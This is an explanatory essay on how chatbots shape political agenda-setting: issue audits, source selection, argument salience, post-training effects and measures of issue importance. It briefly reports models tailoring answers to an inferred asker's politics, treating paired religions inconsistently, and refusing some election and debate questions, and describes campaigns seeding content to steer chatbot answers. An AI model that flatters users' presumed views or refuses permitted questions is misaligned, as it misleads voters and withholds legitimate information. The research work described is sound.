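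The evidence on chatbots is also limited. The US results for search engines come from 2,903 pages, but those for chatbots come from 77 answers, an average of fewer than ten per chatbot and prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so they provide less information than 77 independent answers would. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a version without web access is a poor guide to current chatbots, which routinely search for recent material. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to do an issue audit than as evidence of what chatbots emphasise today.

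One of the results may be less outdated than the others. The chatbots refused to answer some of the questions about the European election, and in the US they rarely named a politician or party, but they always answered when asked which issues to care about. Companies have an obvious reason to stop a chatbot from recommending a candidate, but a list of issues looks harmless, even though it might also influence a vote.

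Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, studied a more recent case, the Norwegian parliamentary election of 2025. His study, published in 2026, compared chatbot answers during the campaign with search results and news websites. With conventional questions, all three gave very similar emphasis to issues and to candidates. They differed mainly on parties, because the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention while the news media concentrated on the largest.

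When Geiß's questions included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots instead emphasised issues and parties specific to that question. On this evidence, people who ask conventional questions get roughly the same issues as each other and as newspaper readers, while people who describe themselves get different ones. Whether chatbots concentrate people's priorities or scatter them could therefore depend on how people ask. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together start a spiral in which people see more and more of what suits their own side.

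Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots' current impact was low. Few voters used them, and those who did mostly asked conventional questions, for which the answers would have had much the same emphasis as the news. Both reasons concern what voters were likely to see, not whether anyone's priorities changed. They could also soon be out of date, because more people may start using chatbots, and a chatbot that remembers a user's job from an earlier conversation could personalise its answer even to a conventional question.

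If chatbots mostly reproduce the issues in the news, they may still matter because they would pass on the media's agenda to people whom newspapers and broadcasters no longer reach. For someone who reads a newspaper every day, the chatbot would repeat the same emphasis, and its influence would be very hard to distinguish from the newspaper's.

### Compared with what?

An audit can report that housing has 30 percent of the mentions in a chatbot's answers. To call this too much or too little, it needs a *baseline*, a distribution of emphasis to compare the answers with. Suppose 15 percent of the city's residents name housing as the most important problem, and 40 percent of local political news is about housing. The same answers then lead to opposite verdicts:

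| Baseline | Housing's share in the baseline | Housing's share in the answers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public priorities | 15% | 30% | +15 points | 2.0 |
| News coverage | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 0.75 |
| Equal attention to ten issues | 10% | 30% | +20 points | 3.0 |

The chatbot overrepresents housing twofold relative to public priorities but underrepresents it by a quarter relative to news coverage. This audit can therefore support the criticism that the chatbot brings up housing too much or too little, depending on the baseline.

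In the US audit, ChatGPT gave less space than news coverage did to issues that mattered slightly more to Republicans or much more to Democrats, and more space to issues that mattered slightly more to Democrats or equally to both. Its answers were nearly proportional to the importance voters gave the issues in surveys. Damião and colleagues say in their discussion that ChatGPT emphasised Republican priorities, which fits the raw count of the most partisan issues but not the comparison with news coverage.

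The European results follow a similar pattern, although they concern parties rather than issues. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the news media did. In Google's responses, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its level in the polls, 32 above its previous election results and 17 above its share of news coverage. The Google finding is more convincing because it holds against all three baselines.

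Each baseline also depends on how it was measured. The US audit used two voter surveys. Pew asked people how important each issue was to their vote, so they could call many issues important, while YouGov asked them for their single most important issue. An issue that nearly everyone considers fairly important but few put first will look much more important in Pew's survey than in YouGov's.

Damião and colleagues coded the full text of the chatbot answers, but for the news baseline they coded only the headlines and web addresses of 18,368 items from the top 20 US newspapers. A headline rarely has room for more than one or two issues, while an answer can list ten. Minor issues will therefore tend to get a larger share in the answers than in the headlines, even if the articles discuss them at length. Coding the full articles would make the comparison fairer. An audit cannot determine whether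 a chatbot should match the news, the public or neither, because that depends on values.

### Which news do chatbots select?

When people ask a chatbot for news, it selects sources as well as subjects. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models with web search for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, ranging from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They did this every evening for a week in May 2025, collecting 504 answers, and searched Google News for the same topics as a comparison.

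Google News returned about 20 different outlets per topic over the week. GPT-4o-Mini returned 11, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 15, although Gemini's difference from Google could have been due to chance. Claude and Gemini returned fewer links, which probably explains some of the gap. The number of links can't explain GPT-4o-Mini's gap, because it returned almost as many as Google News (1,657 against 1,677) from fewer than half as many websites (127 against 291).

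The models also differed in their choice of sources. GPT-4o-Mini favoured more factual and more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, Claude often linked to institutions and civil-society groups, and Gemini's sources leaned slightly left. These patterns held when Minici and colleagues told the models that the reader was, for example, rich or poor, or on the left or the right. They had fixed the topic in advance, so a profile could change the sources but not the issue, and their findings need not conflict with the Norwegian results.

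For the same reason, their audit shows whose reporting a user would see on a given topic but not which topics a chatbot would put first. Google News also doesn't always perform better than chatbots in such comparisons. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, tested ChatGPT-4o on questions about issues and parties and found more partisan bias in Google News than in ChatGPT-4o.

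Asking a chatbot for today's headlines is closer to asking a newspaper editor what matters. When the Reuters Institute tested such requests in an early version of ChatGPT, the output depended heavily on which news websites had blocked the chatbot. A blocked newspaper is left out of the answer, however important its front-page story is. The same prompt could also produce different results over time, for no reason a user could see.

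### Where an answer agenda comes from

A chatbot can draw on its training data and on pages that it finds while answering. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off, and all four showed extensive knowledge of current events from training alone. A chatbot may therefore bring up an issue that was prominent in its training data even when it hasn't searched the web.

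Companies then put the model through post-training, which turns a system that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and the developer's rules. Damião and colleagues suspect that this stage, along with manual moderation, helps explain the refusals and relatively balanced answers in their data. Post-training might also explain why the Norwegian chatbots treated large and small parties alike, since news coverage and votes are spread less evenly. Outsiders cannot easily check these explanations because the companies do not publish enough about how they train their models.

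When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on which pages it can open. Paywalled articles rarely appear in chatbot answers even if they rank high in an ordinary search, and local news appears more often than national news, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). *Revealed*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. The mix of sources can vary widely between studies and chatbots. Fög (2025), a research centre at the University of Zurich, cites an earlier study in which the BBC clearly dominated the sources used by another chatbot, Perplexity, before a British general election.

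Access to websites could affect which issues a chatbot brings up, even if nobody at the AI company chose those issues. If the newspapers that cover pensions most thoroughly charge for access and the websites that write constantly about crime are free, a chatbot will find more about crime. The consultancy Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual accuracy were more open to AI tools than centre-left or highly factual outlets. Nobody has yet traced whether these differences affect the issues in chatbots' answers.

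### Campaigns that write for chatbots

In the 2026 US midterm campaign, candidates and consultants began to write material specifically for chatbots to find. They call this answer engine optimisation or generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting a page to the top of Google. Much of the work is ordinary, such as adding question-and-answer pages to campaign websites and expanding short policy statements into detailed ones.

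The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had little information about Lloyd and did not mention his focus on small businesses. When asked whom to support, one chatbot recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a Q&A about himself on his website, the chatbot's answer changed in his favour. In another case, the research company Caucus AI added material to Wikipedia and found it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later.

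Candidates can also affect whether chatbots recognize that a race exists. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a transit district in the Denver area. When people asked about the race, chatbots sometimes said the office wasn't real. The candidate arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, so that the site would list the race. For a voter like Marta, who asks what is at stake in a local election, leaving out a race could matter more than the order in which a chatbot lists the issues.

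Other plans are more ambitious. Reuters saw a proposal by the firm Visigent for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* reports that the firm suggested hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites the chatbots already cite, and Reddit posts. It would then test the chatbots and keep altering the content until their answers reflected Minogue's platform. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) notes that Reuters did not establish that the campaign adopted the plan. Visigent charges $5,000 to $50,000 a month for political consulting, so it has a financial incentive to make the method sound powerful. Pat Dennis, head of the liberal group American Bridge 21st Century, told NOTUS that nobody had yet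 written the playbook for influencing language models.

The most systematic evidence comes from the Center for Campaign Innovation, which examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for Congress. Campaign websites appeared in 55 percent of the answers but made up only 15 percent of citations, compared with about 30 percent for the regional press. Answers that cited a candidate's own site were no more favourable to the candidate, although they could still repeat the campaign's preferred framing. When researchers asked the same chatbot the same question twice, the two answers had the same favourability rating only 66 percent of the time. Candidates, including Lloyd, who edit their website, ask again and get a better answer may therefore be seeing ordinary variation.

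Presenting an issue consistently may help a party more than any single web page. In a study for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, chatbots repeatedly cited the detailed and clearly labelled issue pages of Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat. Yet they described the Republicans' economic message, which joined energy production to cheaper government, more coherently than the Democrats' scattered arguments. As reported in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, the study attributes this coherence to presenting an issue the same way across campaign material, official records and news coverage. However, chatbots could describe a party's economic message more coherently without making the economy any more prominent in their answers.

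These studies counted citations or rated how candidates came across. None of them asked chatbots an open question like Marta's before and after a campaign published its pages and compared each issue's share of the answers. Campaigns have so far concentrated on questions about particular candidates, for which their own websites are an obvious source. They would probably find it harder to change the answer to "What should I care about in this election?", because a chatbot can draw on all the news about the election and every other candidate's website.

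## Which arguments and solutions do chatbot answers emphasise?

Issue audits count the subjects that chatbots bring up, but emphasis also varies within a single subject. Suppose Marta asks a second chatbot whether the city should build the tram line and gets this answer:

> The planned tram line has divided the city. Taxpayers would pay $900 million, twice what all city schools receive in a year. Construction would close several busy streets for two years. Some say trams reduce air pollution, but few drivers would switch. Trams would shorten many journeys.

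Many readers of the answer would come away thinking that the tram is a bad idea, even though a simple count finds two arguments for it and two against. The arguments against the tram come first and take up far more words, and air pollution is mentioned only to be rebutted. An answer can favour one side in these ways without containing any factual errors.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured this kind of imbalance in answers from eight language models. They use "argument salience" to mean how an answer distributes emphasis across arguments. They studied only the text of the answers, not whether the answers change readers' opinions or priorities.

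### Measuring emphasis within an answer

The method starts with a list of arguments that an answer could make, which is needed to count the ones it leaves out. Suppose the list for the tram has three arguments in favour (less air pollution, shorter journeys, better transport for people without cars) and three against (the cost, disruption during construction, lost parking).

*Coverage* is the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts:

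coverage = arguments asserted ÷ arguments on the list

An answer asserts an argument if it makes the argument without countering it, and dismisses the argument if it mentions it only to counter it. Marta's answer asserts three of the six arguments (cost, disruption and shorter journeys), so its coverage is 50 percent. It covers two of the three arguments against the tram but only one of the three in favour, because the dismissed argument about pollution doesn't count.

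Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked each question five times. For each argument on the list, they worked out the share of the five answers that asserted it, then averaged these shares. For example, an argument that two of the five answers assert has a share of 0.4.

*Elaboration* is the share of an answer's words that goes to a particular argument:

λ(*a*) = *S*(*a*) ÷ *W*

*W* is the length of the answer in words, and *S*(*a*) is the number of words that express argument *a*. A word that expresses several arguments is divided equally among them. In "trams reduce pollution and shorten journeys", the word "trams" counts as half a word for each argument. Connecting words, hedges such as "some say" and points that are not on the list do not count towards any argument.

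Marta's answer is 50 words long. Cost takes up 15 of them (λ = 0.30), disruption takes up 10 (λ = 0.20), and air pollution and shorter journeys take up five each (λ = 0.10). The case against the tram therefore gets 50 percent of the words and the case in favour gets 20 percent. If we count only the arguments that the answer asserts, the share in favour drops to 10 percent. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call this kind of shift *assertion asymmetry*. The calculation slightly understates the imbalance, because the rebuttal "few drivers would switch" also weakens the case for the tram but is not on the list.

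*Position* records which side the first argument supports, which here is the side against.

The remaining measure, *priority*, requires many answers. The researchers asked for shorter and shorter answers and checked which arguments remained. They called an argument "core" if a model asserted it in at least three of its five answers at every word limit from 200 down to 50. If Marta's chatbot still mentioned the cost in 50 words but left out the shorter journeys, cost would have the higher priority.

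This test comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), which applied it to summaries of scientific texts and meetings. The 13 models were quite consistent in what they kept, but their choices only weakly matched what 18 human experts rated as important. An argument that survives a word limit is therefore one that a model reliably keeps, but people may not find it the most important. The models' choices also didn't match the ratings they gave when asked directly which information mattered, so asking a chatbot which arguments it considers important can't replace the test.

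### Which side gets more room

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan took their arguments from ArgKP, a collection of 28 debate topics. A professional debater had summarised the points that online workers made about each topic, producing 243 arguments, 127 for the proposals and 116 against. The researchers turned each topic into a question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and asked for an answer at a ninth-grade reading level, with a limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit. Eight models answered each question five times under each of the six length conditions, for a total of 6,720 answers. Two of Google's models refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, leaving 6,645 answers for analysis.

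Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified each argument as asserted, dismissed or omitted in each answer. Two people independently checked 200 of these classifications. One agreed with the model 93.5 percent of the time and the other 93.0 percent, and they agreed with each other 90.5 percent of the time. When the model classified an argument as dismissed, each person agreed only about 80 percent of the time, so results about dismissal are less certain than the rest.

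No model covered more than 58.4 percent of the arguments on average, even when allowed 1,000 words. Models differed in coverage mostly because they wrote different amounts. At that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280, and Claude's coverage was 8.7 percentage points higher. Among answers of similar length, the models differed much less.

The researchers placed the topics on two axes to see whether the emphasis favoured one political side. The social axis runs from libertarian, which favours individual freedom, to authoritarian, which favours order, tradition and stronger authority. The economic axis runs from left, which favours a larger role for the state, to right, which favours markets. Nineteen topics fell on the social axis and nine on the economic one, with two on both. These labels don't match the usual division between American liberals and conservatives.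 For example, arguments for gun ownership, homeschooling and legal cannabis all count as libertarian.

For each measure the researchers then calculated a *tilt*, which is positive if a model gives more emphasis to libertarian or left arguments. The list contains slightly more of these arguments, so a model that treated every argument alike would have a tilt of +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the economic axis. These are the baselines. The averages across the eight models were well above them:

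| Measure | Social tilt | Above baseline | Economic tilt | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Elaboration | +0.23 | +0.19 | +0.31 | +0.25 |

On priority and elaboration, all eight models were above both the social and economic baselines, although Grok 4 was so close to the economic one that the difference could easily be due to chance. On coverage, all eight were above the social baseline, and all except Grok 4 were above the economic one. Grok 4 was about 0.05 below it. A tilt has no everyday unit, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan interpret only its direction, its size relative to the baseline and the ranking of the models.

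When the researchers excluded dismissed arguments and counted only asserted ones, authoritarian arguments lost a larger share of their space than libertarian ones in every model. This increased the libertarian tilt on the social axis. The shift on the economic axis was small, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 it was slightly to the right.

The first argument was libertarian in 62.5 percent of answers on social topics and left-wing in 57.3 percent on economic topics. Many writers begin with the case for a proposal, and chatbots may do the same. The researchers label the side in favour as libertarian on 10 of the 19 social topics, so this habit alone would produce about 53 percent libertarian openings. They label it as left-wing on six of the nine economic topics, so the habit would produce about 67 percent left-wing openings, more than the models had. The economic figure therefore gives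 little reason to suspect a political tilt, while the social figure gives more. Asking each question both ways round, for instance whether to keep capital punishment as well as whether to abolish it, would show whether the order comes from this habit or from a political tilt.

### How far the result extends

Nine topics is a small sample, and some of them are odd tests of economic ideology. For example, support for subsidising space exploration, journalism or vocational education counts as left-wing. None of the topics covers income tax, health insurance or the minimum wage, so a model could lean left on these nine without leaning left on the economic questions that dominate elections.

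As in an issue audit, the list and the baseline also affect the result. Including a strong argument that is missing from ArgKP does not raise an answer's coverage, but omitting a weak one that is listed lowers it. The baseline gives every listed argument equal weight.

All the answers also came from a single English prompt in which only the question and the word limit varied. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording and language matter. They had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. About 88 percent of the variation came from differences between prompts with the same topic, language and model. Of the rest, language accounted for 62 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent, although part of the language effect could come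 from how the researchers translated the prompts. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's finding that eight models tilt the same way on one prompt may therefore not hold for other prompts.

The models may also have been tailoring their answers to an assumed user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models moved clearly to the right when told that a conservative Republican was asking, but hardly moved to the left when told that the asker was on the left. The models may have been answering as if to a left-leaning asker by default, or answers already on the left may have had little room to move further. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models also covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief.

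Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of unequal treatment, using a method that needs no list of arguments. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, they gave models the same request about paired subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and had another model compare the answers. In one pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length under about ten headings. Asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, then criticised particular laws and movements and added that most Muslims were ordinary people. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, and a user who saw only one could not notice the difference. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent for consistency of tone and framing, and the best of the seven leading models scored 47 percent.

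Comparing answers about paired subjects avoids having to decide which arguments belong on a list, but it requires the subjects to be equivalent. If the evidence for one of two policies is much stronger, honest answers about them should differ.

### What post-training does to emphasis

Researchers can investigate where such patterns come from by comparing a base model (a model before post-training) with the finished assistant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) made this comparison for the solutions models offer to climate change.

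The researchers tested eight families of openly available models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. From each family they used a small base model, its post-trained version and a larger post-trained model. They also tested ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and four fast, cheap models from leading companies. They asked each model for one-sentence answers to 64 variants of a prompt, such as "In a sentence, describe the best concrete action to resolve the climate crisis", and collected 50 answers to each variant. A language model extracted key terms from the 92,800 answers, and the researchers sorted these terms into 48 topics, such as renewable energy, nuclear power and carbon pricing.

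A raw comparison could mislead, because some families of models may mention nuclear power more often than others and some wordings may invite it. Peter and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for each topic. It predicts the probability *p* that an answer from a given model to a given prompt mentions the topic:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* + family effect + prompt effect

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of a mention, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. *α* is the typical log-odds for a small base model. *β* is zero for those base models and has separate values for small and large post-trained models. The family and prompt effects account for differences unrelated to post-training.

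For renewable energy, *β* was 3.8 for the large post-trained models. This is a change in log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of a mention by e^3.8, or about 45. Peter and colleagues describe this as renewable energy becoming almost 50 times more likely to appear, but the probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10 percent of a base model's answers mention renewable energy, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 45 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83 percent, which is roughly eight times as high. Starting from 50 percent, the probability would rise to 98 percent, which is less than double. The change is still very large, though part of it may be due to model size, because this figure compares large post-trained models with small base models.

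Energy efficiency also became more prominent after post-training. The categories that Peter and colleagues call "socio-political approaches" and "alternative economic systems" became rarer. The odds that an answer mentioned nuclear power fell to about a seventh of their earlier level. The four models from leading companies mostly continued these trends, but they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the other post-trained models. Post-training evidently doesn't always affect every topic the same way, and a finding about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

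Peter and colleagues see a preference for technical solutions over social and political change, but their second case study, on poverty and homelessness, makes that harder to accept as a general rule. The large post-trained models had about 11 times the odds of mentioning retraining for workers and about 27 times the odds of mentioning universal basic income. The odds of mentioning landlord law reform fell to about 1/22, and those of mentioning pension reform to about 1/27. A universal basic income would be a major change to the economic system, and in the climate study the researchers had placed "basic income" under alternative economic systems. Mentions of that category declined, but it also included "green finance", so the decline doesn't only reflect fewer radical ideas.

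The prompts may have contributed to the technical emphasis. Every model was asked for something "concrete", and one small post-trained model interpreted this as the building material and recommended a reinforced concrete structure that could withstand climate change. Even when models interpreted the word correctly, it may have steered them towards technologies, because a change in social values sounds less concrete. The prompts also differed between the two groups of models. Base models completed a sentence beginning "If I had to describe", while post-trained models received an instruction, so the regression can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording.

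### When is narrowing a loss?

A one-sentence limit forces a model to choose, so its full answers may differ. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared an older base model, Llama 2, with its post-trained version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, which could change from one attempt to the next. The post-trained model's answers averaged 412 words, resembled each other more and presented both sides far more often.

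Lake and colleagues argue that post-training preserved much of the variety that seemed lost. The post-trained model combined points that had been scattered over several base answers, and most of what it left out was irrelevant or unhelpful. Ten people who each ask a base model about the tram might get one argument each and five between them, while ten who ask a post-trained model might all get the same four. Each person in the second group hears more arguments, although the group as a whole hears fewer.

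This weakens the case that post-training narrows what an individual user sees, but it doesn't settle whether the longer answer's emphasis is fair. Marta's answer also includes both sides. Because Peter and colleagues allowed only one sentence, their models could not combine many solutions as Llama 2 did. Their results are best read as evidence about which solutions a model puts first. That still matters for users who ask for a single recommendation or read only the opening lines.

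Putting one solution first can also be correct. Base models reproduce whatever people have written, including mistakes, so the variety of their answers is a poor measure of quality. In the climate study, one base model produced the claim that temperatures would rise by four degrees or more if people kept eating animals as they do now. The post-trained version's answer was to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy. If the second answer is better supported, giving it more often is an improvement, even though the answers become less varied. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training should remove some content and that diversity is not a goal in itself. They object to the loss of valuable ideas, and cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to argue that social changes can often cut emissions faster and more cheaply than technology alone.

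Researchers need evidence from outside the models to decide whether a particular loss makes answers more accurate. For climate solutions, they could compare how often answers mention each option with independent estimates of its cost and how much it would reduce emissions. That would help with nuclear power, which the small post-trained models and the leading companies' models emphasised so differently that at least one group must mention it too often or too rarely. It would help less with questions about who should bear the costs, or how much economic growth people should give up, because these depend partly on values.

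The same problem applies to the libertarian and left tilts. ArgKP lists the claim that "the death penalty prevents crimes" on one side and the claim that it doesn't deter them on the other. It also lists both the claim that executions save the state money and the claim that they waste it. In any given country, at most one claim in each pair is likely to be right, so an answer that asserted both equally would be less accurate than one that dismissed the false one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not test whether the arguments were sound, and they say that a tilt does not show that a model's emphasis is wrong. Some of the arguments are moral, though. Evidence can't settle whether state killing is wrong in principle, so giving that argument more or less space doesn't make an answer more accurate. Calculating separate tilts for factual and moral arguments would show how much of the imbalance accuracy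 might explain.

Further training can also widen answers or make them more even. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat paired political subjects alike, using about 500 prompts for tone and 500 for helpfulness. Its score for consistent tone and framing rose from 21 to 62 percent, and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent. The training needed both goals because a model that learns only to be consistent can succeed by hedging every answer. The training and the test used the same catalogue of manipulative techniques, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of imbalance the catalogue omits.

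*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for covering the perspectives that people gave on a question. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues had 1,208 Americans judge how well eight models represented their views on 60 questions. The models averaged only between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint was represented. But a model can raise such a score by adding views, including ones that hardly anybody holds or that have no support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, therefore recommends checking that people actually hold the views in an answer or consider them defensible. Even this wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because many people can hold a view that the evidence contradicts.

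## How can a change in what someone considers important be measured?

Audits of chatbot answers measure how much the text emphasizes each issue. To find out whether that emphasis affects which issues people consider important, researchers also have to measure people's views. There is no universally accepted way to do this, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Each common measure captures something slightly different, so a chatbot could seem to change people's priorities on one measure but not on another.

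### The most-important-problem question

The most common measure is the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name a problem without giving them a list. Gallup has asked it since the 1940s, which allows comparisons over decades.

A single answer gives no information about the issues a person leaves out, as Off and Trastulli (2025) point out in *Who prioritises what?* If a chatbot moved air pollution from ninth to third among Marta's concerns, she would answer "housing" both times. Asking for several answers helps. *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, a Dutch study of a voice assistant, asked people to list five issues in order.

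Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories. The British Election Study's *Coding the single most important issue* used a program to code answers and left an answer uncoded if the program's confidence in the category was below 50 percent. Across five rounds of the survey, between 11 and 19 percent of answers ended up without a category. If users in a chatbot study pick up the chatbot's phrases, their answers may be easier for the program to code than other people's, and the two groups could seem to have different priorities when only their wording differs.

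A more basic difficulty is that the question asks about problems. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. People may care a great deal about national defence but not name it in peacetime, because they see nothing wrong with it. Wlezien represents this as a product:

importance as a problem = importance of the issue × how bad things are

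Suppose Marta rates crime 6 out of 10 for importance and 7 for how bad things are, which multiply to 42. She rates the water supply 8 for importance but only 2 for how bad things are, which multiply to 16, so she names crime as the most important problem. A chatbot then tells her that the city's pipes are failing, and she raises the 2 to a 9. The water supply now scores 72, so she names it instead, even though it matters to her no more than before and her view of crime hasn't changed.

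Wlezien tested the argument on Gallup's yearly results from 1973 to 2000. To measure how bad things were, he used an index of the US economy and, as a rough indicator of military threat, how many more Americans disliked Russia than liked it. Together, these accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in how many people named economic problems, just under 60 percent for foreign affairs and 68 percent for everything else. When the economy got worse, fewer people named defence. Changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, which also includes sampling error.

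These percentages are less precise than they look, because they are based on only 28 years of data and series with long trends can move together by coincidence. Dislike of Russia, as an attitude, may also partly reflect how much people cared about foreign affairs. But the basic point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Rewording the question doesn't solve the problem. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that people give "strikingly similar" answers when the question says "issue" instead of "problem".

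In an experiment, real events can't explain a difference between people who used a chatbot and people who didn't, but differences in their beliefs about the world can. Learning that water pipes are failing is a good reason to name water as an important issue, and it resembles what Pingree and Stoycheff call agenda reasoning. But it differs from coming to care more about water. Researchers can separate the two by also asking how well or badly things are going on each issue.

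### Important to the country or to oneself?

People can also give different answers depending on whose problems they have in mind. In spring 2026, Eurobarometer (2026), the European Commission's regular opinion survey, asked people in the EU for the two most important issues facing their country and the two most important they were facing personally. Eurobarometer found large differences:

| Issue | Facing the country | Facing me personally |
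|---|---|---|
| Rising prices | 36% | 52% |
| Health | 11% | 18% |
| Immigration | 11% | 5% |

The comparison isn't exact, because people chose from different lists. Only the personal list included pensions and taxation, for example. Still, people name immigration and health equally often as national issues, but name health more than three times as often as immigration when asked about personal issues. A chatbot study that asked only about national issues could therefore miss a change in which personal issues people consider important, or vice versa.

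Some people seem to answer a third question, about what everyone else is discussing. *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections* (Johns, 2010) found that in 2005 people often named issues that were prominent in the campaign even if they didn't know much about them. *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2020) likewise warns that people often name issues they have heard a lot about rather than ones that matter to them. This is a serious concern when measuring a chatbot's effect, because the user has just read a lot about an issue. The Dutch study addressed it with separate questions about the most important issues in the country and in the news. If only the answer about the news changes, people have noticed which issues are getting attention but haven't made them priorities.

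### Ratings, rankings and trade-offs

Researchers can list issues and have people rate each one instead of asking an open question. Ratings cover issues that nobody would put first, and they can pick up small changes. Off and Trastulli used surveys in which people said whether each of 12 goals should have high, medium or low priority, which let them distinguish people who cared moderately about an issue from those who hardly cared.

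The drawback is that people can call everything important. Hanretty and colleagues note that people are reluctant to label an issue unimportant, particularly one that has been in the news, even if they care little about it. An issue that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise, as probably happened with inflation in New Haven. People also use scales differently, so a rating of 9 out of 10 may not mean the same thing to everyone, a problem raised in The Loop's *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?* This matters less when researchers compare the same person's ratings before and after a conversation, if the person uses the scale the same way both times.

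When people rank issues, moving one up means moving another down. A chatbot that made every issue seem more urgent by the same amount would therefore raise people's ratings of every issue but leave their rankings unchanged. Rankings also don't show how much more one issue matters than another. A person's top two issues may be almost tied, or one may matter to them far more than all the others combined.

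Long lists are tedious to rank, so some researchers ask people to compare two issues at a time. Eight issues make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), which is still a lot to ask of one person. *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes estimating each person's priorities from such choices with a statistical model. The aim is to recover both the order of the issues and how far apart they are in importance, without overburdening people.

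Hanretty and colleagues use a less direct kind of trade-off. Their study covered 34 UK policy issues, each with five possible positions. Each participant gave their own position on seven issues, then chose three times between two imaginary candidates with randomly assigned positions on three of those seven. If disagreement about the death penalty reduces a candidate's support more than disagreement about tax does, the death penalty counts as more important. The death penalty mattered a lot to British voters, but the main parties were not debating it, so it would probably not have shown up in answers to an open question about the country's problems.

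The researchers needed to know people's own positions because opposite reactions can cancel out. Suppose half of voters support the death penalty, half oppose it, and none care about anything else. A candidate who supports it gains and loses the same number of votes, so the average effect of the position is zero, even though the death penalty is the only issue these voters care about.

This method doesn't rely on people's insight into their own minds, which may be poor. In theory, voters should give more weight to the issues they call important. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) found no sign of this in American election surveys from 1979 and 1980. But Off and Trastulli cite many studies in which opinions on an issue predict votes better among people who consider the issue important.

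Ratings may still be useful even if Niemi and Bartels are right, because perceived importance is a person's own judgement and the obvious way to find it out is to ask. Choices between candidates show how much weight an issue has in a decision, which is closer to what priming changes. The two measures can give different results, since a person can sincerely believe that climate change is the most important issue in the world and still choose a candidate based on tax policy.

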